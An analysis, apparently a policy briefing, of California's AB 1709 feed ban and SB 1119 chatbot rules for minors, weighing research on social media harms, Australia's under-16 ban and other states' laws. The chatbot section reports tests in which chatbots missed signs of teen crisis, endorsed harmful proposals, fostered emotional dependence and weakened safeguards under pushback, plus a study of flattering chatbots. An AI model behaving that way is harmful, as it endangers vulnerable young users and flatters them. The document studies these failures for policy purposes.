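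A natural experiment avoids much of this difficulty. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could compare students who had just gained access with students elsewhere who were still waiting. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people normally differ, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.)

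The study is good evidence that social media can cause harm, but it doesn't support AB 1709 in particular. Most colleges had access to Facebook before it launched its news feed in September 2006. According to the study, the most likely explanation for the harm was that students compared themselves unfavorably with others. A 14-year-old can still make such comparisons in a chronological feed of her friends' posts.

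### How large is the harm?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* influenced Australia's ban, thinks the harm is large. He points out that depression, self-harm and suicide among young teenagers rose sharply in the United States after about 2010, as teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones, and that trends were similar in several other Western countries. The committee noted that rates of teenage depression had risen by roughly 150% by 2021. Other researchers reply that the timing alone is weak evidence of the cause, and that more screening and changes in how hospitals record self-harm account for part of the increase.

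Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that the data show at most a correlation. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that even reviews of many earlier reviews have found only small associations. The psychologist Amy Orben put the correlation between social media use and lower well-being at 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That means differences in use account for only about 1% to 2% of the differences in well-being.

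The Assembly committee replied that the correlation between childhood lead exposure and IQ is also only 0.11, and that this was enough to justify a public health campaign. A small correlation can matter when millions of children are exposed. However, scientists know from other evidence that lead damages the brain, and they have no equally strong evidence on social media.

An average can also hide large differences between children. In *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, a research review for clinicians, Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) reject a simple screen-time model. They link risk more closely to a teenager's own vulnerability, compulsive use, and harmful or algorithmically amplified content. If they are right, the average effect could be small even if some teenagers are seriously harmed, because most are little affected or even benefit. The committee acknowledged that teenagers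 who use social media for about an hour a day may do better than those who don't use it at all.

### AB 1709's findings

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the version it considered in June, the bill's findings cover evidence that platforms have addictive features, the link between those features and poor mental health, and the state's interest in protecting children from products designed to exploit their vulnerabilities.

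The claimed link to harm holds for heavy or compulsive use of social media as a whole. It is less certain for individual features, because most researchers asked teenagers how long or how compulsively they used an app, not whether the app ranked their feed. Company documents from the recent trials support the claim about design more than health research does. Assemblymember Lowenthal overstated the evidence when he told the committee that the harms were "well researched and proven".

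The evidence for a minimum age is mixed. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben and colleagues, 2022) reported that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. Those ages are all below California's limit of 16, but the pattern appeared again at 19. Susan Sawyer, who co-wrote the Melbourne study, suggested that Australia consider a lower age limit because the greatest harm seems to come earlier. According to *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026), parents, schools and age at first use may be as important for mental health as restricting access.

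### Experiments that changed feeds, autoplay or use

In an experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random, so a difference between the groups probably results from the change itself. These six come closest to what AB 1709 does:

- **Time-ordered feeds.** Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some adult users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months in 2020. More than 40,000 people took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy posts. Some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. The researchers measured political attitudes, which hardly changed, and not mental health.
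- **Autoplay for adults.** Schaffner and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, had some of 76 American users turn autoplay off. They watched less each day, in shorter sessions.
- **Autoplay for preschoolers.** Hiniker and colleagues (2018), in *Coco's Videos*, tested a video player in 24 homes for three weeks. When it automatically played more videos after the ones a child had chosen, children watched for longer and were less likely to stop by themselves, and parents had to step in more often.
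- **One hour a day.** Davis and Goldfield (2025), in *Limiting social media use decreases depression, anxiety, and fear of missing out*, studied 220 emotionally distressed students aged 17 to 25. Those who cut their use to about an hour a day for three weeks reported less depression and anxiety than those who didn't.
- **Almost no leisure screen time.** Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, studied 181 Danish children and teenagers, who were about nine years old on average. Families in one group limited all leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. Emotional and behavioral problems fell by about half a standard deviation, but parents did the rating and knew which group their children were in.
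- **Leaving the platform.** Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid adults to leave one platform for six weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who left for only a week.

Only two of the six experiments included anyone under 16, and neither tested a social media feed, so none shows that a time-ordered feed improves a 14-year-old's mental health. The first three suggest that AB 1709 would reduce the time teenagers spend on these apps, since ranked feeds and autoplay seem to keep people watching. The other three suggest that spending less time on them has a tiny to moderate benefit, which may be largest for young people who are already distressed.

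Researchers also disagree about what the experiments show as a group. Haidt and his colleagues list 24 experiments and similar studies, of which, by their count, 19 found significant evidence of harm. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (2024) and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt replied that Ferguson had mixed experiments lasting a day, when people may miss their apps, with longer ones that more often found a benefit from cutting back.

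Experiments on individuals could also underestimate the effect of a law, because a girl who gives up Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay on it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) found that American college students wanted about $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month by themselves, but on average would have paid to have everyone at their college give it up together. AB 1709 would change the feeds of all Californians under 16 at once, so none of them would miss out on things their friends could still see.

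Researchers in Bradford and Cambridge announced a trial in January 2026 that could provide some of the missing evidence. It would limit the time pupils aged 12 to 15 spend on social media and compare groups within the same schools, but it would not test the effects of feeds.

### Australia's ban on accounts

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The Assembly committee attributed those accounts to 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, but that is roughly the total number of Australian children of those ages, many of whom had no account.

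The number of closed accounts gave an exaggerated impression of the ban's effect. Many children had several accounts, some of which they may no longer have used, and could open new ones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, shortly before the ban and three months after it began:

| Measure | Before | After three months |
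|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Agreed that children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

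The main reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). More than a third had given an age of 16 or over, and few needed more complicated methods.

Independent researchers found much the same. For *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and about three months after it began. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that 9% to 29% used someone else's account.

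Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which could suggest that the ban had some effect. Barnes and her colleagues tested this by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, who should otherwise be similar. They found no clear difference, but they had designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

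Later figures are mixed. *Australia sees teenagers return to social media despite world's first usage ban* (Purnell, 2026) reports that 26% of Australians aged 13 to 15 were on TikTok in July, only one percentage point fewer than before the ban. A commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) found that 78% of under-16s still used social media. Companies have kept closing accounts. Meta (2026) reported closing more than 750,000 on Facebook and Instagram by 30 June, and by December its figure for the first year was 1.5 million, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Because children can open new accounts, only further surveys can show whether fewer of them now have one.

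### Moves to other services, and well-being

Some children moved to other services, though not always to the less regulated ones that critics of AB 1709 had predicted. Children in eSafety's survey used messaging apps and online games more often after the ban. The share using Reddit rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though the ban covers Reddit. The commercial survey found that some children moved to YouTube Kids, which is designed for children, and to the chat service Discord. eSafety found no significant change in the use of AI chatbots (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

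More worryingly, parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12 became less aware of their children's social media use. Some children may be hiding their use, while some parents may assume that the ban has ended it. In either case, a child who sees something frightening online may be less likely to get help at home.

Sleep, self-esteem, well-being and psychological distress did not change significantly. About 65% of children said the ban had no impact on them, 20% reported a negative impact and 12% a positive one. Before the ban began, 44% had expected a negative impact.

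The survey could have missed a benefit from leaving social media. The share of children with accounts fell by only 10.3 percentage points. Even if losing an account improved a child's well-being by half a standard deviation, far more than most experiments have found, the average for all children would have improved by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The smallest change in average scores that eSafety found statistically significant was 0.09. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the ban's effects from those of the school calendar or other events.

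Better evidence is coming. eSafety will survey the children for two years, and Barnes and her colleagues planned a second follow-up for December 2026. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will measure young people's mental health and thinking skills in four rounds.

### What carries over to California

Australia's experience with enforcement is the most directly relevant to California. Many Australian children kept their accounts because nobody had asked their age. The age check required by AB 1709 should catch more such children, but a false age entered on a phone can defeat it, as false ages did in Australia.

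Children have different reasons to evade the two laws. An Australian 14-year-old who obeys the ban loses her account, her contacts and her messages on that platform. A Californian can keep all three if the platform offers her a restricted account, so she has less reason to lie about her age or move elsewhere. One Australian child worried about losing Snapchat because colleagues at work used it to swap shifts. AB 1709 exempts private messages, so it wouldn't cause that problem unless Snapchat closed the account. Children will probably be more tempted to evade AB 1709 on apps like TikTok, where recommended videos are the main attraction.

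Children in Australia also often use platforms without their own accounts, so AB 1709's effect depends partly on whether courts read its unclear definition of "user" to include people who haven't logged in.

Australia's results on well-being provide almost no evidence about the effects of banning features. Its law is meant to remove teenagers' accounts, along with their benefits and harms, while AB 1709 leaves the accounts in place and changes what appears in them. A Californian teenager could see fewer strangers' videos about extreme dieting but still spend three hours a day comparing herself with her classmates. The Australian evidence becomes much more relevant if a company deletes under-16s' accounts instead of changing them.

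### What isolated teenagers could lose

The Trevor Project told the Senate Judiciary Committee that LGBTQ+ young people with access to affirming online spaces have significantly lower odds of attempting suicide. As with much of the evidence of harm, the link may not be causal, because teenagers who find such spaces may already have more supportive families or better mental health. *Social Media Use and Health and Well-being of Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, Transgender, and Queer Youth* (Berger et al., 2022) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that social media may help these young people find friends, support and a sense of identity, but that the evidence was weak.

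California legislators cited the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory for its warnings about harm. The advisory also says that online support from peers can be especially important for young people from racial, ethnic, sexual and gender minorities.

The loss would be smaller under AB 1709 than under an account ban, but it would not disappear. A gay 14-year-old in a small town could still follow a support group, message its members and search for others like him. But he would have to know what to search for and be willing to type it into a phone his parents might check. A personalized feed can show him supportive posts without a search, but it can also show him hostile ones, and no experiment described here has measured which matters more.

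Researchers can't yet answer the question with Australian data either. Some children in eSafety's survey said they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, but only 11 of the 803 were trans or gender diverse, too few to analyze separately. eSafety plans to compare LGBTQ+ children and other groups in later rounds, if enough of them take part.

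## Evidence on chatbot risks and the required safeguards

SB 1119, the companion chatbot law, has less research behind it than AB 1709, because these chatbots reached most teenagers only in the past few years. Tests with simulated teenagers show that chatbots often miss signs of danger. But controlled studies of how chatbots affect loneliness have mostly involved adults, and much of the evidence for the law's safeguards comes from other technologies.

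### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but estimates of how many use one for company or support depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about chatbots in general. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for Common Sense Media, Robb and Mann (2025) asked about "AI companions", meaning digital friends or characters, and counted ChatGPT if teenagers used it that way. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) included children as young as nine.

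| Survey | Young people | Ever used | Personal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | AI companion: 72% | Social interaction or relationships: 33%, including emotional support: 12% |
| Pew, September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Chatbot: 64% | Casual conversation: 16%; emotional support or advice: 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Chatbot: 67% | Discussing feelings or personal problems: 37% of those who use AI |

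The last figure is higher partly because it includes children who had done this only once or twice. Only 13% of young AI users did so every week. Schoolwork, information and entertainment were much more common uses in both the Pew and 2026 surveys.

The claim that nearly a third of teenagers find talking with an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking with friends comes from the 2025 survey, although Wiener's article links to the 2026 one. The exact figure is 31%, made up of 21% who found the two about equally satisfying and 10% who found the AI more satisfying. Another 67% found the AI less satisfying. These are shares of all 1,060 teenagers surveyed, including the 28% who had never used an AI companion and so had no such conversations to compare. The 31% figure could be higher or lower among users.

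Among those who had used a companion, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, but 33% had discussed something important with it instead of with a person. In the 2026 survey, 5% of children said they would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first. The share was 14% among children who often felt lonely.

### Tests with fictional teenagers in distress

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots by having a researcher pose as a teenager facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two pediatricians rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. General-purpose assistants replied appropriately in 83% of conversations, compared with 22% for companion apps. They gave a referral to a specific service in 73% of conversations, compared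 with 11% for companion apps.

Other tests from 2025 also found frequent failures. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) presented ten therapy and companion bots with harmful or unwise proposals from three fictional teenagers. The bots endorsed 19 of 60 proposals, and no bot opposed all of them. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, it received harmful content 44% of the time, according to the research review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*.

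Companies have since replaced many of the models in these tests. The review reports that newer versions respond much better when a young person states suicidal thoughts directly. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, but found that their safeguards weakened in long conversations. The company Mpathic tested models on role plays that clinicians designed, though not specifically for teenagers. The models handled explicit suicide risk better than signs of an eating disorder that a user presented as dieting or discipline, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

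The largest recent test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that indirect signs are still a serious problem. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and an AI model playing teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote the 106 basic scenarios, and another AI model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the conversations with and without a prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

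| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

An operator could use a similar prompt after receiving an age signal. The results suggest that information about a user's age can make a chatbot much less likely to foster dependence, but won't by itself make it better at recognizing a crisis.

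Without the prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. More than 90% of the chatbots did worse on emotional dependence when the teenager turned down outside help.

The researchers in this study counted both harmful replies and omissions, such as not asking whether the teenager was safe, as failures, so the 43.3% can't be compared with the 44% in the earlier test. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, and a finished app may have extra filters. Because the tests used different scenarios and scoring, they can't show how much chatbots have improved overall.

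Surveys can show what real teenagers remember, but not how often chatbots fail. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, another research review, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown them something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age.

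### Loneliness, dependence and possible benefits

Children who often use AI are more likely to be lonely. In the 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. As with social media, this link doesn't show which one causes the other. Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse.

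In a 2025 experiment by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those free to choose any topic. Participants who used it most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, but this is only a correlation because they chose how long to use it. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot.

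Experiments on flattery give clearer evidence of harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a Stanford study in which a single conversation with an overly agreeable chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict and more certain that they were right. Participants also trusted agreeable chatbots more, which gives companies a reason to keep them that way. The findings support SB 1119's limit on flattery, though the study was not about children.

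Other experiments found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking with an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. Their longest experiment lasted only a week. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, on 210 adults with mental health problems or at risk of them. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list. Clinical staff monitored Therabot's conversations, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary companion apps.

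Teenagers also report some benefits. Robb and Mann found that 39% of companion users said they had applied in real life social skills they practiced with an AI. This finding supports Newsom's objection to keeping minors off chatbots altogether.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Reminders alone probably won't help much, because many users already know they are talking to software. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. The app displayed a notice above its chats that everything the characters said was made up. His case shows that a child can know a character is artificial and still become attached to it, though one case can't prove that reminders never work.

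The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that reminders could even deepen the distress of isolated people who confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else.

A notice that the chatbot is an AI doesn't correct young people's more common mistakes, which are about what AI can do. In the 2026 survey, only 35% of children knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones, and 40% thought AI was responsible for what it told them.

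### Time limits

The one-hour session limit has some indirect support, since safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. It may prevent some failures, but many happen before it applies. The conversations in the *SAFE-Teen* test lasted no more than 20 exchanges, which a teenager could finish well within an hour.

The two-hour daily limit would reduce heavy use if children obeyed it. Experience with video games in Asia suggests that many might not:

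- **China** limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days in 2019. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a change among minors. China tightened the limit in 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays. A Chinese industry association reported a year later that more than 75% of young players were playing for less than three hours a week, but it had an interest in showing that the policy worked.
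- **South Korea** blocked under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 and abolished the rule at the start of 2022. Choi and colleagues (2018) found little practical effect on teenagers' internet use or sleep.

In both countries, children could use an adult's identity or switch to something the rule did not cover. Children in California could similarly switch to another company's chatbot or enter a false age on their phones.

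### Parental controls

Parental controls help only if parents use them. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's.

SB 1119 partly avoids this problem because its strictest settings apply until a parent changes them. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of default settings and found that defaults usually had a considerable effect on what people chose. SB 1119's defaults also give teenagers who want more time a reason to link a parent's account, so the rate of linking may be higher for chatbots than it was for Snapchat.

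Parental controls don't make chatbots' replies safe. Common Sense Media's testers found serious failures even when using teenagers' accounts with parental controls switched on where possible, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

### Crisis referrals

Chatbots often fail to give referrals. In the 2026 survey, only 39% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI, and 48% of those who felt lonely, had ever received information from a chatbot about mental health support. Not all of these children needed a referral, but the tests with fictional teenagers suggest that chatbots fail to refer some who do.

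A referral can work better if it deals with a person's reasons for not seeking help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this in an experiment on Koko, an online peer-support service. Users in crisis who received a short exercise addressing those reasons were 23% more likely than the comparison group to report using a crisis service. SB 1119 requires a clear referral but not this kind of encouragement, so an operator could comply with a less effective message.

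### Alerts to parents

In the 2026 survey, only 33% of children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot told a trusted adult, so alerts could bring help to some who would not ask for it. But Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear that a health professional they confide in will call their parents. The same fear could keep some from confiding in a chatbot that sends alerts.

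The other difficulty is that serious risk is rare, so even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 1 million minors, of whom 2,000 are at risk. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- correct alerts: 2,000 × 90% = 1,800
- false alerts: 998,000 × 1% = 9,980

The table compares this detector with two stricter ones.

| At-risk children caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Children missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
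|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 200 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,800 | 998 | 200 | 64% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1,200 | 998 | 800 | 55% |

A parent who receives an alert from the first detector should take it seriously but not assume it is right. About 85% of alerts would concern a child who was not at risk, perhaps one who was joking, writing a story or worried about a friend. A calm conversation is a better response than punishment or a search of the child's phone. The absence of an alert doesn't prove that a child is safe either, because the detector misses 200 children who are at risk.

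False alarms could also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the children who were not at risk each month, and the errors were independent, about 11% of those children would trigger at least one false alert within a year.

SB 1119 reduces the number of alerts by requiring a "credible and imminent threat" and a linked account. If only 2% of accounts were linked, as on Snapchat, the first detector would send parents 36 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. The operator could still show a helpline to every child it flagged. It makes sense for operators to set a lower threshold for the helpline, because a mistaken helpline message takes up a few seconds of a child's time, while a mistaken alert can damage trust at home.

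The 0.2% assumed in the example is close to OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The assumed 90% detection rate may be optimistic for indirect signs, because chatbots often failed to respond to them in *SAFE-Teen*, although a separate detector could do better than the chatbot itself.

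The closest comparison for false alarms comes from schools. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, had judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts from Gaggle, a program that monitors students' accounts, to be non-issues. That rate is better than the first detector's in the table but worse than the other two's. When OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, it acknowledged that some would be false alarms and described a review by trained staff. It gave no error rate, and SB 1119 doesn't require operators to publish one.

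### Audits

Tests like *SAFE-Teen* show that an auditor who examined a chatbot's replies as well as the company's paperwork could find failures the company had missed or ignored. The evidence that audits lead companies to fix problems comes from other sources.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied companies whose face-analysis software had performed badly in a public audit. Within months, the companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. That audit named the companies and published their error rates. SB 1119 requires operators to publish only a general summary, so public pressure may be weaker under the bill.

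The auditor's incentives matter as well. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared auditors whom polluting factories chose and paid with auditors who were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund. The second group reported emissions more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. If chatbot operators choose and pay their own auditors, California may need to check some of the audits itself.

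## How California's rules compare with those of other states and countries

AB 1709 appears to be the first state ban on personalized feeds that a parent cannot lift. Press reports called its ban on addictive features the first, but in 2024 Utah passed a ban on autoplay for minors and New York passed limits on personalized feeds. Newsom presented the 13 laws as the strongest of their kind in the nation, which is true of some parts of the package but not others.

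### Social media laws in six states

| Law | Ages | Main rule | Can a parent consent? | Age check | Public enforcement and maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1709 | Under 16 | No personalized feeds or autoplay | No | Device signal or an SB 976 method | Attorney General and local prosecutors; $50,000 per child | Starts 1 January 2027; three companies have sued |
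| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | No personalized feeds or related night notifications | Yes | Methods that pass yearly accuracy tests | Attorney General; $5,000 per violation | Starts 25 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |
| Virginia, SB 854 | Under 16 | One hour a day on each platform | Yes | Required | Attorney General; $7,500 per violation | Blocked; appeal argued in October |
| Florida, HB 3 | Under 16 | No accounts under 14 | Only at 14 or 15 | No set method | Attorney General; $50,000 per violation | Enforceable |
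| Utah, Minor Protection in Social Media Act | Under 18 | No autoplay, endless scrolling or notifications that prompt repeated use | Only for privacy settings | Required | Consumer protection agency; $2,500 per violation | Blocked since September 2024; state has appealed |
| Nebraska, LB 383 | Under 18 | No account without a parent's consent | Yes | Required | Attorney General; $2,500 per violation | Main rules blocked |

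**New York** has the law most like California's. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the country. New York passed its law first, in June 2024, but California's limits on feeds under SB 976 took effect earlier.

New York's final rules are also more precise than AB 1709 about which platforms they cover. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the rules cover a platform if its monthly users spend at least 20% of their time there on addictive feeds, measured over six months. AB 1709 sets no percentage.

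NetChoice sued over the New York rules on 23 November, arguing that they interfere with how platforms arrange speech and burden the privacy of adults who want personalized feeds, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026).

A federal judge blocked **Virginia's** social media time limit on 27 February 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports, and a divided appeals court refused in August to lift the block (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026)). At a hearing in late October, one appeals judge told the state's lawyer that the law had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. California's SB 976 also sets a one-hour default, but only for the personalized feed, so a teenager who reaches the limit can still use the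 rest of the app.

Three appeals judges unanimously overturned the injunction against **Florida's** HB 3 on 14 October, and the case will return to the trial court (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). Like an earlier panel, the judges thought the law was probably content-neutral. They noted that it applies only to platforms that use both algorithms and at least one of several addictive features. Florida uses addictive features to decide which platforms must exclude children, while California tells platforms to remove the features and lets children stay.

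**Utah's** law is the main evidence against the "first" claim, because it went further than AB 1709 on scrolling and notifications and covered everyone under 18. Its opponents persuaded a trial judge that it violated the First Amendment. According to the news site Missoula Current, Judge Jerome Holmes doubted at the appeal hearing that courts can always separate a platform's functions from its content, because some "functional structures" actually "capture content". The companies suing over AB 1709 could make the same argument about feeds.

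A court blocked most of **Nebraska's** social media law days before it was due to take effect on 1 July. It blocked the age checks and the consent rule as a content-based restriction on speech, according to NetChoice's *Court Blocks Nebraska’s Digital I.D.-for-Speech Law for Social Media*. The court refused part of NetChoice's request.

Rulings in other states are also split. In June, an appeals court revived Ohio's rule that children under 16 need a parent's consent to use social media (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio’s Social Media Limits for Minors*, 2026). In October, another let Georgia enforce its age-check law (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*).

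Arkansas barred platforms from practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, but a judge found that wording probably too vague, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). California's AB 1709 is less open to that challenge because it names feeds and autoplay. But it also lets the Attorney General add features, and its description of those features refers to compulsive use, so a company could challenge an added feature on the same ground.

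### Chatbot laws in six states

| Law | Whom it protects | Main rules | Parental controls and age checks | Who can sue, and for how much | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 (2026) | Under 18 | Default time limits, 14 kinds of barred conduct, crisis protocol, audits | Both, though an operator may protect all users instead of checking ages | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for each violation; families, actual damages | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
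| New York, AI companion law (2025) | All ages | Crisis protocol; notice that the companion is an AI, repeated every three hours | Neither | Attorney General, up to $15,000 a day | November 2025 |
| Utah, HB 452 (2025) | All ages | Notices and limits on data sales and advertising, for mental health chatbots only | Neither | Consumer protection agency, up to $2,500 per violation | May 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 1806 (2025) | All ages | No therapy by AI | Neither | State licensing agency, up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
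| Washington, HB 2225 (2026) | All ages, with extra rules for minors | Crisis protocol; hourly AI notices and no manipulative engagement techniques for minors | Neither | Attorney General, up to $7,500 per violation; individuals | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (2026) | All ages, with extra rules for minors | Crisis protocol; break reminders and limits on sexual content for minors | Neither | Individuals, at least $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |

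SB 243 still applies to users of all ages in California. Only its annual reports start in July 2027, although EPIC gives that as the law's effective date.

None of the other five laws has a daily time limit or an independent audit, but they are stricter than SB 1119 on a few points. Illinois bans AI therapy for everyone, while SB 1119 requires only reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to treat a child. Washington requires a reminder every hour that the chatbot is not human, while SB 1119 requires one only "periodically". In Oregon, a family can recover $1,000 per violation without proving a larger loss, but SB 1119 sets no minimum.

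California's toy moratorium has no equivalent in any of these five laws.

### Rules in other countries

**Australia's** ban on accounts for under-16s has no exception for parental consent, and courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million (roughly US$30 million to $35 million) on platforms that don't take reasonable steps to enforce it. AB 1709's maximum penalty for negligence would reach that amount if about 1,200 to 1,400 children were involved.

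The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in April that Indonesia, France, Denmark, Spain, Germany, Greece and Malaysia had passed or were considering age limits, typically of 15 or 16.

**The United Kingdom** concentrates on what children see. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, platforms that use personalized recommendations must keep posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Since July 2025, those that allow such posts must also use effective age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A separate British code on children's data requires services to turn profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. In March 2026 the government opened a consultation on a minimum age for social media and limits on addictive features.

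A 14-year-old in Britain can have a feed based on her viewing history, as long as the platform filters out harmful content. California's AB 1709 forbids that feed but doesn't require platforms to filter anything, so a 14-year-old there could still see posts about extreme dieting in a chronological feed of accounts she follows.

**France** passed a law in 2023 that required a parent's consent for users under 15, but it never took effect because of doubts that it was compatible with European Union law. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted to bar under-15s from social media, and the Senate passed a different version in the spring.

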